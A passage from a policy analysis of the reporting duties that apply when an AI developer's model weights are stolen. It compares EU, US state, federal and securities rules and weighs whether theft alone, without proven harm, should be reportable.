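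If the intruder instead copied the checkpoint from a contractor's server, the contractor would not have to report to California or New York, because the state laws place that duty on the company that trained the model. The EU Code would still apply to the developer, but its five-day deadline starts only when the developer learns of the theft. A contractor that took three weeks to mention the theft would delay the report by three weeks without the developer breaking the rule, which is another reason for the contract to require early notice. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a contractor that processes personal data for a developer to report any breach of that data to the developer without undue delay, whatever their contract says.

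If the developer were listed in the United States, it would also have to decide whether the theft was material. It almost certainly would be for a company whose value depends largely on one model, but might not be for one with large businesses outside AI, such as Microsoft or Alphabet. If managers decided on Monday that the theft was material, the company would have to file by Friday 5 February, a day before the EU deadline. Reports to the AI Office and the two states are largely confidential, but this filing would be public, so the thief could read it. It would have to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, but the company could leave out technical details that would hinder its response if disclosed.

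The poisoned package could also have reached apps that the developer sells in the EU. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents affecting the security of their products, with a first warning due within 24 hours. That report would be about the infected product, so the developer might mention the package but not the stolen model.

### Whether theft alone should be reportable

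The main reason to require a report before anyone comes to harm is that the government can still act on it by warning likely targets, looking for the thief and checking whether other developers installed the same package. An agency that received three similar reports in a week could also recognise a campaign that none of the victims had noticed. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* presented this kind of disclosure as a benefit of the original RAISE Act and gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what companies would have to report.

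The injury condition also requires linking an injury to the theft, which may be impossible. If someone uses a stolen model to design a weapon, investigators cannot tell from the weapon which model was used. A developer could honestly conclude that it had no evidence of an injury from the theft, and never report the theft.

Companies can reasonably object that in the first days after a break-in, the people who would write the report are also trying to remove the intruder, and that early findings are often wrong. LiteLLM, for example, later had to correct some of what it had published during an investigation. But the EU Code and both federal bills cover only the most advanced models, whose theft should be rare, and the Code accepts an incomplete first report. A page about what is known so far should take one person a few hours to write, and a lawyer could do most of that work.

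The reports could also help attackers. A government file describing how thieves reached the weights of several leading developers would be a valuable target. The AI Incident Reporting Act would protect the reports from public-records requests, but it would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each one. A developer could leave the exact flaw out of its first report and disclose it after fixing it.

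Developers may also fear that an honest report will be used against them. The same bill would prevent courts and regulators from using a report against the company that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This should make companies more willing to report early. The protection would also make it harder to penalise a developer whose carelessness caused the theft, since the authorities would have to gather evidence independently. That is probably a reasonable trade-off, because the government needs to know about a stolen model quickly and can establish fault later.

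If a thief copies an old model weaker than ones anybody can download, a report would help nobody except perhaps the owner. New York's first version dealt with this by requiring evidence of increased risk, but it left that judgement to the developer, which has a reason to understate the risk. A simpler rule would require a report unless the stolen model is no more capable than a public one. The EU Code already makes this exemption for its security measures.

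It is harder to decide how certain a developer must be of a theft before it has to report one. A developer with poor logs may find no sign of a theft and still face a one-in-four chance that the intruder has its weights. If the law required a report only when the developer believed a theft had occurred, this developer might never have to report, while a competitor with complete logs would. Both federal bills avoid rewarding poor logs by making unauthorised access to the weights reportable as well. Taken literally, that would include an engineer opening the wrong folder, so regulators could exempt cases where the developer can show from its logs that nobody copied anything.
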